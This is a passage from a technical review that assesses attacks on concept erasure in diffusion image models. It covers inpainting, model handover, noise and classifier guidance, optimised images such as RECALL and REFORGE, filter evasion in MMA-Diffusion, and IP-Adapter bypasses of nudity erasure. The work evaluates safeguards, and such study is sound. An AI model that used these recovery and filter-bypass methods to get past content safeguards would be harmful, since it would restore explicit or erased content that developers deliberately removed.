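The researchers use Task Vector as their example of a method that resists text attacks but can still inpaint. Textual Inversion had recovered the object in only 6.2% of images from these models, yet one of them completed Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably, and the method's score inside the mask is close to RECE's. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues from the same group, casts doubt on that score. It lists the same three averages but matches them to different methods: 23.9 for gradient ascent, 24.8 for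 Task Vector and 25.9 for ESD-u. The standard deviations for gradient ascent and ESD-u are the same in both papers, so the averages seem to have been put in the wrong columns in one of them.

By the workshop paper's figures, Task Vector was one of the two methods that inpainted worst, as expected from its other results. The model did complete *Starry Night*, but that is a single famous painting, and the model was given four fifths of it.

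### Finishing what the original model began

The erased model has to do more in the handover test. After 5 of 50 steps, the latent is at about the 90% mark of the noise schedule, where the picture's coefficient is 0.12. After 10 steps, the coefficient is 0.19. This picture is only the original model's early estimate of the final image, a blurry layout without detail. The erased model does the remaining 80% or 90% of the steps with the original prompt, which should push an ESD model's image away from the concept at every step.

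UCE models nevertheless produced a recognisable object in 42.7% of images when they took over after 5 steps and 62.1% when they took over after 10, compared with 4.4% when they worked alone and 78.0% for the unerased model. UCE seems to suppress the object mainly in the first few steps, when the latent holds almost no picture and the prompt has to determine the layout. Once there is a layout, the edited model seems to continue much as it would have before the edit.

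The researchers call it surprising that RECE and STEREO reproduced erased concepts in this test. Optimised prompts succeed far less often against RECE than against UCE (7.2% against 26.8%), but the erased concept returns in 36.5% and 45.4% of RECE's handovers. This contrast is understandable because RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit on more embeddings of the concept, which covers more of the text side but leaves the same layers untouched. Even a text attack, Textual Inversion, had already recovered the object in 58.2% of RECE's images.

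STEREO's result is more troubling for anyone hoping that enough text-side training will erase a concept. When the STEREO model takes over after 5 steps, it draws the object in 3.2% of images and looks as thorough as gradient ascent. When it takes over after 10, it draws the object in 21.2%. A tester who tried only the 5-step handover would have concluded that STEREO removes the concept.

Between the two handovers, ESD-u rises only slightly, from 32.5% to 36.9%, while ESD-x rises from 37.8% to 54.8%. A clearer layout should help ESD-x more, because it leaves the drawing layers intact while ESD-u changes them, so the difference is consistent with the formulas. However, these figures are averages over ten objects, and both methods leave much of the erased concepts in the model.

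At 5 steps, it seems unlikely that the half-formed latent would force every model to produce the object, because STEREO, Task Vector and gradient ascent received similar latents and produced it in at most 3.2% of images. It is harder to be sure at 10 steps. These three models are also the worst at drawing everything else.

### Added noise and a guiding classifier

Two further tests interfere with the sampling instead of supplying part of a picture. In one, the researchers added extra random noise to the latent after every denoising step. They reasoned that an erased model may retain the concept but steer sampling away from it, in which case the added noise could move the latent to a region where the model can still generate the concept.

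A proof sketch in the paper concludes that the extra noise gives the concept a nonzero probability of appearing. This conclusion is very weak because Gaussian noise can in principle turn any latent into any other, so the probability is also nonzero for a model that has never seen a church. The sketch also assumes that some knowledge of the concept remains, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

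For each prompt, the researchers made 24 images under different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. UCE models drew the object from a plain prompt in 4.4% of images. If every image had that chance independently, 24 ordinary tries would produce at least one success about 66% of the time. The chances are surely not independent, since some objects come back more easily than others, but a 21.9% success rate after picking the best of 24 is weak evidence that the noise helped.

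A comparison with ordinary samplers supports the same conclusion. The plain-prompt figures come from deterministic sampling. Switching to a standard random sampler alone brought them to 16.9% for UCE, 20.4% for ESD-x and 13.0% for ESD-u. The additional noise and the selection then raised them to 21.9%, 30.7% and 27.7%. For UCE, at least, most of the increase came from a sampler that many people already use.

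The noise test has the advantage of never showing the model a church. Choosing one image out of 24 adds less than five bits of information, far too little to describe a church, so when a clear one appears, the knowledge almost certainly came from the model. For UCE and the two versions of ESD, the noise test results are therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than the inpainting scores, even though the percentages are lower.

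The other test trains a small classifier to estimate, from a noisy latent, the probability that it contains the erased concept. At each step the sampler moves the latent in the direction that raises this estimate:

$$z_t\;\leftarrow\;z_t-s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}L(z_t,t).$$

Here L is the classifier's loss for the answer "the concept is present", s sets the strength of the push, and σ_t scales it to the current noise level. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* gives results for this guidance alone and in combination with the added noise:

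| Method | Classifier guidance | Guidance and extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With both together, UCE and ESD-x come within five points of the unerased model. The classifier learned what the object looks like, so its gradient adds information about the concept to the latent. But the same procedure recovered almost nothing from the gradient-ascent models, so the gradient cannot produce the object without a denoiser that can turn rough changes to the latent into a proper picture.

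Task Vector's 30.2% is stronger evidence of remaining knowledge than its disputed inpainting score. Task Vector models barely responded to a partly generated image or a learned embedding, but they did respond when steered steadily throughout sampling.

### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* explains these differences with two accounts of how erasure works. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts how the prompt steers generation, so the prompt "church" leads to a different image. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the unconditional likelihood of churches, meaning their probability when no prompt is given. The prompt may still steer generation towards churches, but the model is now less likely to produce them and generates something similar instead.

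The distinction between avoidance and removal fits the two ends of the table well. UCE and ESD-x fail nearly every test, as methods that only redirect the prompt should, and gradient ascent passes nearly every one. The distinction fits the methods in between less well. Task Vector resists handovers after 5 steps as well as gradient ascent does, but classifier guidance recovers the concept from it almost as often as from RECE. STEREO resists extra noise but fails when given a clearer layout. If the methods differed only in how far they had moved from avoidance to removal, every test should rank them in the same order. The researchers also say that the division is not absolute.

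They also looked at what the models draw in place of the erased concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tend to settle on one consistent substitute as the erasure gets stronger, while the ESD models produce a variety of images. In the workshop paper, Lu and colleagues call the substitutes "memory sinks" and use Textual Inversion to find an embedding for each, showing that the original model could already draw them. This is suggestive, but an avoidance method can also produce a consistent substitute. For example, if UCE gives "church" the effect of "house", the model will draw houses every time.

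Lu and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that prompt-based methods end in avoidance and methods that learn from example images end in removal. They leave open whether a prompt-based method could achieve removal. STEREO, which the later paper added, comes close using adversarial text, although the second handover shows that it does not fully remove the concept. Gradient ascent is not purely image-based, since its training images come with their prompts.

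The methods that resist best also do the most harm to everything else. Accuracy on other concepts is between 70.4% and 75.0% for UCE, RECE and ESD, but 60.4% for Task Vector, 52.8% for STEREO and 52.2% for gradient ascent. This general damage can explain at most part of these models' failure to draw churches. Gradient ascent keeps about 70% of UCE's accuracy on other concepts, and UCE recovers in 62.1% of the later handovers. If general damage were the whole difference between them, gradient ascent should recover in about 43%, but it recovers in only 3.2%. Most of the loss must be specific to the erased object or to things like it.

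None of the tests measures the unconditional likelihood. According to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, the visual-context and noise tests kept the original prompt when trying to recover concepts, so a failure might come from the prompt still pushing the image away from the concept. Giving the model the same partial pictures with an empty prompt would test more directly whether it avoids a concept or has lost it. The model should then do better on churches, for example, if it only avoids them, but not if it has lost them.

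### Starting from a picture of something else

The tests so far used pictures of the erased concept. ConceptAgent, a system from *Whispers in the Noise* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), instead applies SDEdit to an altered picture of a substitute object. It uses a language model to choose a permitted object with a similar shape, which for a golf ball might be another round object. The erased model draws the substitute, and ConceptAgent cuts out its silhouette, gives it the erased object's usual colours and adds noise. The erased model then denoises the result with a prompt that describes the object's appearance.

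Sun and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasure with UCE, RECE and SPEED, which restricts its weight edit to directions that should not affect other concepts. They scored 200 images per object with an image classifier. Each pair below gives the figure for the erased model with a plain prompt, then the figure for ConceptAgent with GPT-5 as the language model.

| Model | Golf ball | Tench | Garbage truck |
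|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 95.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| UCE | 0.5% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 79.0% | 0.5% → 78.0% |
| RECE | 0.0% → 77.0% | 0.0% → 72.0% | 0.0% → 67.0% |
| SPEED | 31.0% → 75.5% | 45.0% → 67.5% | 4.5% → 73.0% |

The method worked about as well when Gemini 3.0 or a smaller Qwen model replaced GPT-5. Selection again inflates the percentages, because one of the agents ranks the candidates and keeps the best.

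The attack uses no weights or gradients, but the tester must be able to start generation from a picture they choose. Testers can therefore run it on a service with an image-to-image function, but not on one that accepts only text.

Sun and colleagues argue that they succeed because the prompt matters most in the early steps and the contents of the latent matter more later, which is close to what the handover results suggest. They offer a theorem that compares the size of the empty-prompt prediction with the size of the guidance term. They assume that the larger of the two decides what the picture shows, and the whole argument depends on that assumption.

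Their experiments with switching models are more persuasive. The concept stayed in the picture when the original model began with the concept's prompt and then continued with no text, but it did not come back when the erased model began and the original took over. These results are example images rather than success rates, but they agree with the 62.1% that UCE reached after the original model had run a fifth of the steps.

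This explanation does not apply to all erasure methods. Gradient ascent stayed at 3.2% even when the original model had produced the same kind of start, so some edits clearly affect the later steps. ConceptAgent has not been tested against gradient ascent, Task Vector or STEREO.

ConceptAgent's results are also less clear evidence of retained knowledge than they first seem. The input for a golf ball includes a round shape, the right colours and a description of the surface, which together nearly specify one even though no golf ball is shown. A model that had never seen a golf ball might combine them into something that the classifier accepts. A tench or a garbage truck is harder to assemble from an outline and a few adjectives, so the high rates for those two are stronger evidence.

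### What a completed picture is evidence of

Giving an erased model part of a picture can show that it still turns a hint of the concept into the full thing, and the evidence is more convincing when the hint is small. The handover after 5 steps is therefore the most useful of the picture tests, because the latent holds so little and several models given the same start did not draw the object. With inpainting or light noise, the model could produce most of the image by copying the input and using its general skill at cleaning up images. Neither study reports a negative control, a run on a model that cannot know the concept, which is needed to properly distinguish these explanations from remaining knowledge of the concept.

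When a test fails to recover the concept, the result is no easier to interpret. STEREO passed at one handover and did much worse at the next, while Task Vector passed at both but failed the test that used a classifier. Each test uses only one kind of hint, and none optimises its pictures or layouts against the erased model, as a determined attacker would.

A developer deciding whether to offer image editing may care less about where the recovered concept comes from than about whether it can be recovered at all. A model erased with UCE will probably complete a user's partial picture of a church, whether or not the model retains the concept. But a user who uploads most of the picture already has most of what the model would produce. ConceptAgent is more worrying for the developer because its user starts with no picture of the erased object and ends up with one.

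## Tests that optimise an image input together with a prompt

A tester can use an algorithm to optimise an image before submitting it with a prompt. Studies of this method report high success rates, but ordinary images with ordinary prompts also recover many erased concepts. The important measure is therefore how much optimisation raises the success rate above that of ordinary inputs.

### An earlier attack with a different target

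*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attacks image generators through both text and image inputs. To get past filters that reject prompts containing listed words, the text attack searches for a string that avoids those words but has nearly the same text embedding as a forbidden prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83.4% of these strings produced explicit content in at least one of four images, compared with 76.7% on Safe Latent Diffusion, an inference-time method.

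The image part targeted the safety checker that Stable Diffusion can run on finished images. The checker compares an image's CLIP embedding with stored embeddings of unwanted concepts and blacks out the image if any similarity exceeds its threshold. Yang and colleagues made small changes to a picture submitted for editing so that the edited result would score below these thresholds.

Bypassing a safety checker differs from recovering an erased concept because the generator behind the checker can already draw the unwanted content. The attack only has to get the result past the checker, whereas an attack on an erased model has to make the generator draw something it otherwise would not. *Mirage* (2026), which presents a later attack without this requirement, points out that the image part of the attack also needs access to the checker's internals.

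### What RECALL optimises

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, used optimised pictures against erased models directly. Their attack, RECALL, needs white-box access, a prompt for the erased concept and one reference image. It starts from a picture that is mostly random noise with some of the reference mixed in. It encodes this picture and the reference as latents, adds the same noise to both, and compares the erased denoiser's predictions for them under the same prompt c:

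$$L=\big\|\epsilon(z_t^{\text{ref}},c)-\epsilon(z_t^{\text{adv}},c)\big\|^2.$$

The procedure uses the gradient of this loss to update the adjustable latent, z^adv. At intervals, it also mixes in a little more of the reference. The decoder then turns the latent into a picture, which the erased model receives with the original prompt. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* distinguishes this from optimising the starting noise, because RECALL changes the latent of a picture before the model adds noise to it.

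The loss is zero when the adjustable latent equals the reference latent, so if the optimisation succeeded completely, the attack would submit the reference image itself. A tester could do that without any optimisation. Any advantage RECALL has over that simple test must come from the remaining differences between its picture and the reference, or from the way the procedure runs. Under the published settings, mixing alone would make the picture roughly half reference by the end of a full run.

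### How much the optimisation adds

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD, UCE, RECE, AdvUnlearn and Receler. Of the other five, FMN redirects the model's attention away from the concept, SPM adds small adapters, and MACE combines a closed-form edit with light fine-tuning. DoCo trains the model against a second network, and ConceptPrune removes the neurons most associated with the concept.

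The tests used 50 prompts each for churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style, and 142 for nudity. All prompts for a concept shared one reference image. The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, over the ten methods. "Optimised prompt" refers to UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that adds optimised text to the prompt.

| Concept | Prompt alone | Picture alone | Picture and prompt | Optimised prompt | RECALL |
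|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 19.0 | 83.2 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 97.0 |
| Church | 26.4 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| Van Gogh | 59.6 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Nudity | 24.3 | 9.0 | 27.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |

(The paper prints 73.4 for RECALL on churches, but its ten entries average 73.6.)

An unoptimised picture of a parachute, submitted with an ordinary prompt, succeeded in 69.2% of attempts, more often than the optimised prompts did. The results for each method show that this left little room for optimisation to improve the rate. The last column gives RECALL's rate minus the highest rate among the three unoptimised inputs.

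| Parachute | Prompt alone | Picture alone | Picture and prompt | RECALL | Gain over picture and prompt | Gain over best unoptimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4 | 20 | 94 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| FMN | 54 | 92 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| SPM | 24 | 96 | 88 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4 | 88 | 52 | 94 | 42 | 6 |
| MACE | 2 | 92 | 72 | 100 | 28 | 8 |
| RECE | 2 | 86 | 48 | 88 | 40 | 2 |
| DoCo | 8 | 96 | 50 | 98 | 48 | 2 |
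| UCE | 2 | 90 | 60 | 96 | 36 | 6 |
| Receler | 2 | 88 | 32 | 94 | 62 | 6 |
| ConceptPrune | 88 | 84 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

RECALL scores 27.8 points higher on average than the unoptimised picture and prompt together. But a tester can also leave out the prompt, and the best unoptimised input for each method averages 92.6%, only 4.4 points below RECALL. With 50 prompts, each image accounts for 2 points.

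For seven of the ten methods, adding the prompt to the picture made a parachute less likely. The earlier picture tests always kept the prompt, so they lacked a comparison like this. The result is what one would expect if the erased models can still draw parachutes but steer away from them when prompted. However, a model without a prompt may just reproduce the parachute in the picture it was given.

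AdvUnlearn's score can be used to estimate how the original model would perform. AdvUnlearn's final version changes only the text encoder, so without a prompt its denoiser should treat a picture much as the original model does. If Liu and colleagues used that version, the original model would score roughly 88% on the picture alone. Eight of the other nine methods score between 84% and 96%, so they seem to have barely changed how the model handles this picture without text.

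ESD is the exception, producing a parachute in 4% of attempts from the prompt alone, 20% from the picture alone, and 94% from the two together. Simple copying does not explain the increase, because the model had the same picture to copy when there was no prompt. The 20% rate would make sense if these were ESD-u models, whose training changes layers outside cross-attention. The 94% rate is harder to explain, since the erased word should push the image away from parachutes. Perhaps the other words in the prompts helped, because they describe whole scenes.

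Churches give a different result:

| Church | Prompt alone | Picture alone | Picture and prompt | RECALL | Gain over picture and prompt | Gain over best unoptimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16 | 4 | 46 | 96 | 50 | 50 |
| FMN | 52 | 18 | 66 | 100 | 34 | 34 |
| SPM | 44 | 20 | 66 | 98 | 32 | 32 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 8 | 4 | 62 | 58 | 54 |
| MACE | 4 | 16 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 34 |
| RECE | 4 | 18 | 4 | 46 | 42 | 28 |
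| DoCo | 44 | 12 | 60 | 98 | 38 | 38 |
| UCE | 6 | 20 | 8 | 68 | 60 | 48 |
| Receler | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| ConceptPrune | 92 | 20 | 80 | 98 | 18 | 6 |

On the church task, the best unoptimised input averages 40.8%, and RECALL adds 32.8 points. The church picture alone succeeds at most 20% of the time with any erasure method. It succeeds only 8% of the time with AdvUnlearn, the stand-in for the unerased model, so the classifier probably didn't recognise this church reliably once it had passed through the model. RECALL therefore can't have reached 96% on ESD or 68% on UCE just by returning the reference picture. Its church results are better evidence of retained knowledge than its parachute results, although the rates are lower.

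For Van Gogh's style, image optimisation has no clear advantage over text optimisation. An image counts as a success if Van Gogh is among the style classifier's ten best guesses, which is a lenient standard. For nudity, the best unoptimised input averages 30.6%, so RECALL adds about 50 points. On two further sets of nudity prompts, one of them published with *MMA-Diffusion*, RECALL averaged 88.2% and 65.4%.

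### Where the gain comes from

RECALL's gain may not come entirely from the gradient. The procedure stops as soon as the concept appears and fails only if the concept has not appeared by the last step, so it gets many chances, while the unoptimised inputs appear to get one. It also keeps adding reference content, and Liu and colleagues found that success rose with the reference's share of the initial picture before levelling off.

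Two of their other experiments suggest that repeated chances and added content do not fully explain the results. Success fell when they made the gradient steps very small, so the gradient seems to contribute. When they ran the nudity attack on ESD and UCE with unsuitable reference images, including one of a bird, success dropped towards the rate for the prompt alone, so repeated chances do little without a relevant picture. A run with the usual mixing and stopping but no gradient steps would separate these effects properly.

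Comparisons between RECALL and other attacks are less reliable than comparisons between RECALL and unoptimised pictures, because an attack can do worse when other researchers run it. When Liu and colleagues ran the classifier-guided noise test from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, it recovered churches from UCE in 16% of attempts and parachutes in 22%. In the original paper, guidance with extra noise had recovered 75.6% on average over ten objects. The gap is very large, although the models and objects differ.

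### Adversarially trained erasure

AdvUnlearn resists optimised text much better than optimised images, as the loss formulas suggested. UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises text, recovered churches in 4% of attempts and RECALL in 62%. For parachutes, the rates were 14% and 94%. On nudity, an unoptimised image with a prompt succeeded in 7.0% of attempts and RECALL in 60.6%, so testing only unoptimised images would have badly overestimated the protection.

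Receler puts its erasers inside the denoiser, after the cross-attention layers, so they operate on every input. RECALL recovers churches from it in 20% of attempts, the lowest rate in either object table, but it recovers parachutes in 94%, and the image alone recovers them in 88%. The church result is not enough to conclude that erasers in the denoiser protect against image inputs.

RECALL recovered parachutes from models erased with RECE in 88% of attempts, compared with 34% for optimised prompts. For churches, optimised prompts did slightly better, at 52% compared with 46%. Image attacks are therefore not always stronger, even against a method designed to resist text attacks.

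### Whether the outputs are copies

Liu and colleagues argue that RECALL draws on the erased model's own knowledge and does not merely reproduce the reference image. Their main evidence is the variety of the successful outputs, which they measure in three ways. By one measure, a distance between features from the vision network DINO, RECALL's outputs are more varied than those from the reference image alone or with a prompt, and about as varied as those from text attacks, which give the model no image.

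They also tried three other reference images from the internet and found that the attack didn't depend on one particular image. The success rate for churches stayed between 92% and 96% on ESD and between 66% and 72% on UCE, and the variety of the outputs hardly changed.

These results rule out wholesale copying, because 50 copies of one picture would not be varied. The model could still be copying part of the reference, since the measures compare the outputs only with one another. If it took the same church from the reference and placed it in 50 different scenes to match the 50 prompts, the outputs could still score well on variety. Random noise in the starting picture also adds variety, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared runs with and without it.

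They also report that RECALL's outputs match their prompts better than those of text attacks, with an average CLIP score of 30.28 against 28.00 for UnlearnDiffAtk. RECALL should have some advantage here because it leaves the prompt unchanged, while text attacks add unrelated words to it or replace it. CLIP scores measure only how well the picture suits the prompt, not whether the church came from the model or from the reference.

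It is also unclear how much of the input picture reaches the denoiser. RECALL's pseudocode raises the noise to the schedule's maximum before generating, which on Stable Diffusion's schedule would multiply the picture by a coefficient of only 0.07. If the erased models drew churches from so weak a signal, most of each church must have come from the models themselves. But the parachute picture succeeded 83.2% of the time without a prompt, which is hard to believe at that noise level, so more of the picture probably survived, at least in those runs.

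### An attack without access to the erased model

*REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with RECALL, tries a similar attack with black-box access. The tester can submit a picture and a prompt to the erased model and see the result, but runs the optimisation on a public proxy model.

REFORGE first reduces a reference image to rough strokes, which keep the layout and main colours but lose fine detail. It then uses the proxy's cross-attention to find the parts of the picture that correspond to the concept's name, and adjusts mainly those parts to move the picture's latent closer to the reference's latent. The optimisation does not use the erased model, and the loss is again zero at the reference itself. Because the procedure blurs the picture and then partly restores it, the obvious baseline would be the untouched reference or the strokes alone.

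Zou and colleagues report neither comparison. Their baselines are plain prompts and three text attacks, one of which is the text part of *MMA-Diffusion*. The RECALL study offers a partial substitute because both studies took their parachute prompts from the same source and used the same type of image classifier. The last column below gives the RECALL study's rates for an unoptimised picture with a prompt. All rates are percentages.

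| Parachute | Prompt alone | Best text attack | REFORGE | Unoptimised picture and prompt (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.6 | 44.4 | 93.3 | 94 |
| UCE | 6.7 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.4 | 6.7 | 57.8 | 52 |
| DoCo | 46.7 | 64.4 | 91.1 | 50 |
| MACE | 6.7 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 72 |
| ConceptPrune | 95.6 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 98 |
| Average | 29.3 | 42.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

On average, REFORGE does no better than an unoptimised image did in the other study. The reference images and sampling settings differ between the studies, so comparing individual rows gives only a rough guide. Still, REFORGE's large lead over text attacks could come almost entirely from submitting an image at all.

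REFORGE's lead over plain prompts was smaller on the other concepts. It averaged 66.6% for nudity, compared with 47.7% for plain prompts, and 75.0% for Van Gogh's style, compared with 71.2%. Against AdvUnlearn, it reached 62.7% on nudity, compared with 4.7% for plain prompts, but only 20.8% on Van Gogh's style. RECALL reached 92% on Van Gogh's style against AdvUnlearn, though under a more generous counting rule.

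REFORGE also clearly fails against MACE. It recovered nudity in 14.7% of attempts, less than the 24.0% for plain prompts, and parachutes in 11.1%. RECALL recovered parachutes from MACE in every attempt, and even an unoptimised picture with a prompt did so in 72%, so white-box access can't fully explain the difference. REFORGE's stroke-like pictures may lose detail that MACE models need, or the two studies may have used different versions of MACE.

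The attack takes about 35 seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card, and Zou and colleagues allowed ten calls to the erased model. They present it as applicable to closed commercial services, but all their targets were derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their proxy was another Stable Diffusion model. Erasure normally leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the proxy and the target probably encode pictures in nearly the same way. A closed service may use a different encoder, add its own filters or accept no image input.

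RECALL has been tested on a somewhat wider range of models. After erasure with UCE, it recovered churches in 92% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 94% on 2.1, and parachutes in 96% and 98%. No rates are given for an unoptimised picture on these versions, and the parachute results on version 1.4 show that an ordinary picture can account for much of such a rate. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 also both use U-Nets, and Liu and colleagues leave other architectures and black-box versions of the attack to future work.

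## Image-prompt adapters and structural controls on erased models

In the tests described so far, the tester's picture became part of the latent. An image-prompt adapter instead supplies the picture as a second prompt alongside the text, and generation starts from random noise, so the denoiser has to generate the whole image itself. However, the adapter adds its own trained weights, which the erasure did not edit.

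### How IP-Adapter adds an image prompt

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, built a widely used adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a single embedding, and a small projection network turns that into four vectors of the same length as the text embeddings. Each of the denoiser's 16 cross-attention layers gains a new key matrix and a new value matrix for these vectors. The layer then adds two attention outputs:

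$$Z=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V+\lambda\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V'.$$

K and V come from the text, K′ and V′ come from the picture, and both terms use the same queries Q. The weight λ sets the strength of the image prompt, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as if it had no adapter. To generate from a picture alone, Ye and colleagues leave the text prompt empty and set λ to 1.

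Ye and colleagues trained only the adapter, about 22 million weights, on roughly 10 million captioned pictures and kept the rest of the model frozen. The adapter therefore also works on other models fine-tuned from the same base. They attached it to three such community models and to Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining. An erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 is also closely related to the base model, so a ready-made adapter should fit it too.

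The image prompt contains much less detail than a starting picture. It has four vectors of 768 numbers, or 3,072 numbers in total, compared with 16,384 in the latent of a 512-pixel picture. All four vectors come from one embedding that summarises the whole image. A church photograph is reduced to something like "a grey stone church under cloud", and the denoiser generates a new church from that summary. According to Ye and colleagues, the outputs resemble the reference in content and style but don't closely reproduce its particular subject. A second version of the adapter, which uses 16 vectors computed from finer features, follows the reference more closely, including its spatial layout.

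### Which edits an image prompt bypasses

The matrices that UCE edits appear only in the first term of the formula. Ye and colleagues started training the adapter's own matrices from copies of the original text matrices, which are the unedited versions of the weights that UCE changes.

Suppose that, for one feature, the word "church" originally contributes 1.0 towards a church and a picture of a church contributes 0.8. With both inputs, the total is 1.8 in the original model and 0.8 in a model where UCE has reduced the word's contribution to 0. With an empty prompt, the total is 0.8 in both models. An ESD-x edit might instead make the word's contribution −0.8, which would cancel the picture's. A tester could avoid this by leaving the prompt empty, or could outweigh the negative contribution by raising λ.

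The separation is exact only in the first cross-attention layer. Later queries come from features that have passed through edited layers, so the edit can change which parts of the image prompt they attend to. This effect should be small if the text prompt is empty and the edit has preserved the empty prompt's keys and values.

Edits to the text encoder are even easier to bypass, because the image prompt goes through a separate image encoder. This applies to AdvUnlearn's final version, HiRM and *TEA* (text encoder alignment, 2026).

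SPM shows that an eraser can sit in layers the adapter uses and still do little. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, change a layer's output from Wx to

$$Wx+\gamma(p)\,\big(v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}x\big)\,v_{\text{sig}},$$

where v_sig is the erasing signal, v_reg controls its size, and γ(p) depends on the text prompt p. The value of γ is the larger of two numbers: the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. A prompt containing "church" turns the church eraser fully on. With an empty prompt, the second number is 0 and only the CLIP similarity is left. That similarity was just 0.46 for a long sentence that did name Van Gogh, so an image prompt with no text should leave the eraser well below full strength.

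Other methods make their changes at points the image signal must pass through. In Receler, Huang and colleagues place erasers after cross-attention, so they should also act on the adapter's contribution. *GRACE* (2026) adds small trained networks to the denoiser's intermediate features. Han and Li (2026) report in *ForceForget* that SafeGen regulates the self-attention layers using images, and that DuMo works through the skip connections that carry features across the U-Net. ForceForget itself trains the queries, keys and values of cross-attention, and the adapter uses the same queries.

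The architecture therefore suggests the following predictions for an image prompt used with empty text:

| Erasure method | Where it intervenes | Expected effect on the image prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn (final version), HiRM, TEA | Text encoder | Almost none |
| UCE, RECE | Text keys and values | Small, through later queries |
| SPM | Signal scaled by the text prompt | Small, because the signal is mostly off |
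| ESD-x, ForceForget | Cross-attention, including shared queries | Possibly some |
| Receler | Output of cross-attention | Possibly large |
| ESD-u, GRACE, SafeGen, DuMo | Other features or layers of the denoiser | Possibly large |

The last two rows are the least certain, because an edit can act on the image signal and still fail to detect the concept in it. Receler's erasers, for example, were trained to suppress the concept when a text prompt introduced it.

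Co-Erasing, Li and colleagues' method, addresses this mismatch during training. It attaches an image branch like IP-Adapter's, feeds in pictures of the concept along with its name, and trains the whole U-Net to move away from both. The developer removes the branch after training. Training on images should make Co-Erasing one of the best candidates for resisting an adapter, but the attacks in its main experiments all use text.

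### The direct test on ESD-u

Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, seem to have published the only direct test of IP-Adapter on models with text-based erasure. They wanted to show that a harmless-looking picture could make an adapter-equipped model produce explicit images. They made barely visible changes to 20 paintings so that the image encoder's features for each one, which the denoiser receives, moved close to those of an explicit picture.

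They paired each painting with 50 text prompts and scored the outputs with NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's safety checker. For comparison, they ran Ring-A-Bell, a text attack. The unerased adapter results below are for λ = 1.

| Model | Input | NudeNet | Safety checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | Ordinary painting | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Unerased | Explicit reference | 99.2% | 100% |
| Unerased | Altered painting | 81.4% | 95.3% |
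| ESD-u | Altered painting | nearly 80% | nearly 80% |
| Unerased | Text attack | 58.5% | 79.2% |
| ESD-u | Text attack | 35.4% | 39.8% |

ESD-u reduced the text attack's success by about 40% on one detector and by half on the other, but it reduced the adapter's success by only about a sixth on the safety checker and hardly at all on NudeNet. NudeNet missed 5.6% of the explicit outputs from this adapter and the unerased model, so a difference of a few points means little.

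This is a poor result for shared-layer edits. ESD-u's erasure barely weakened the image signal, even though that signal passes through all the layers ESD-u trains. Training on the concept's name seems to have had little effect on generation from image prompts.

Chen and colleagues argue that ESD-u has not erased the concept globally, because its rates rise with the adapter's weight. That rise alone is weak evidence, because part of it reflects a stronger image prompt. On the unerased model, NudeNet's rate for altered paintings also rises, from 20.5% at λ = 0.25 to 83.1% at λ = 0.75. ESD-u's high final rate is more convincing, because the adapter only supplies features and ESD-u's denoiser must still be able to turn them into a picture.

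The experiment didn't test unaltered explicit references on the erased model. These worked better than altered paintings on the unerased model, so they would probably work at least as well on ESD-u. No published adapter test seems to cover UCE, or erased objects such as churches. If ESD-u offers so little protection, UCE should offer even less, but this is a prediction from the architecture.

Chen and colleagues also tried two defences that intervene during sampling: Safe Latent Diffusion and a negative prompt, which steers guidance away from a text description of the unwanted content. An image prompt can't bypass these defences entirely, because they change the combined noise prediction at every step. Both lowered the rates, but a stronger image prompt raised them again, except with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting. The stronger settings also made outputs less faithful to harmless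 image prompts, so their protection comes partly from weakening the influence of image prompts in general.

A third defence replaced the adapter's image encoder with one trained to resist small changes to its input. It balanced safety and fidelity about as well as ESD-u and depended less on the adapter's weight. But this training makes the encoder represent a slightly altered painting much like the original, so there is no reason to expect it to stop the encoder from representing an unaltered photograph of a church as a church.

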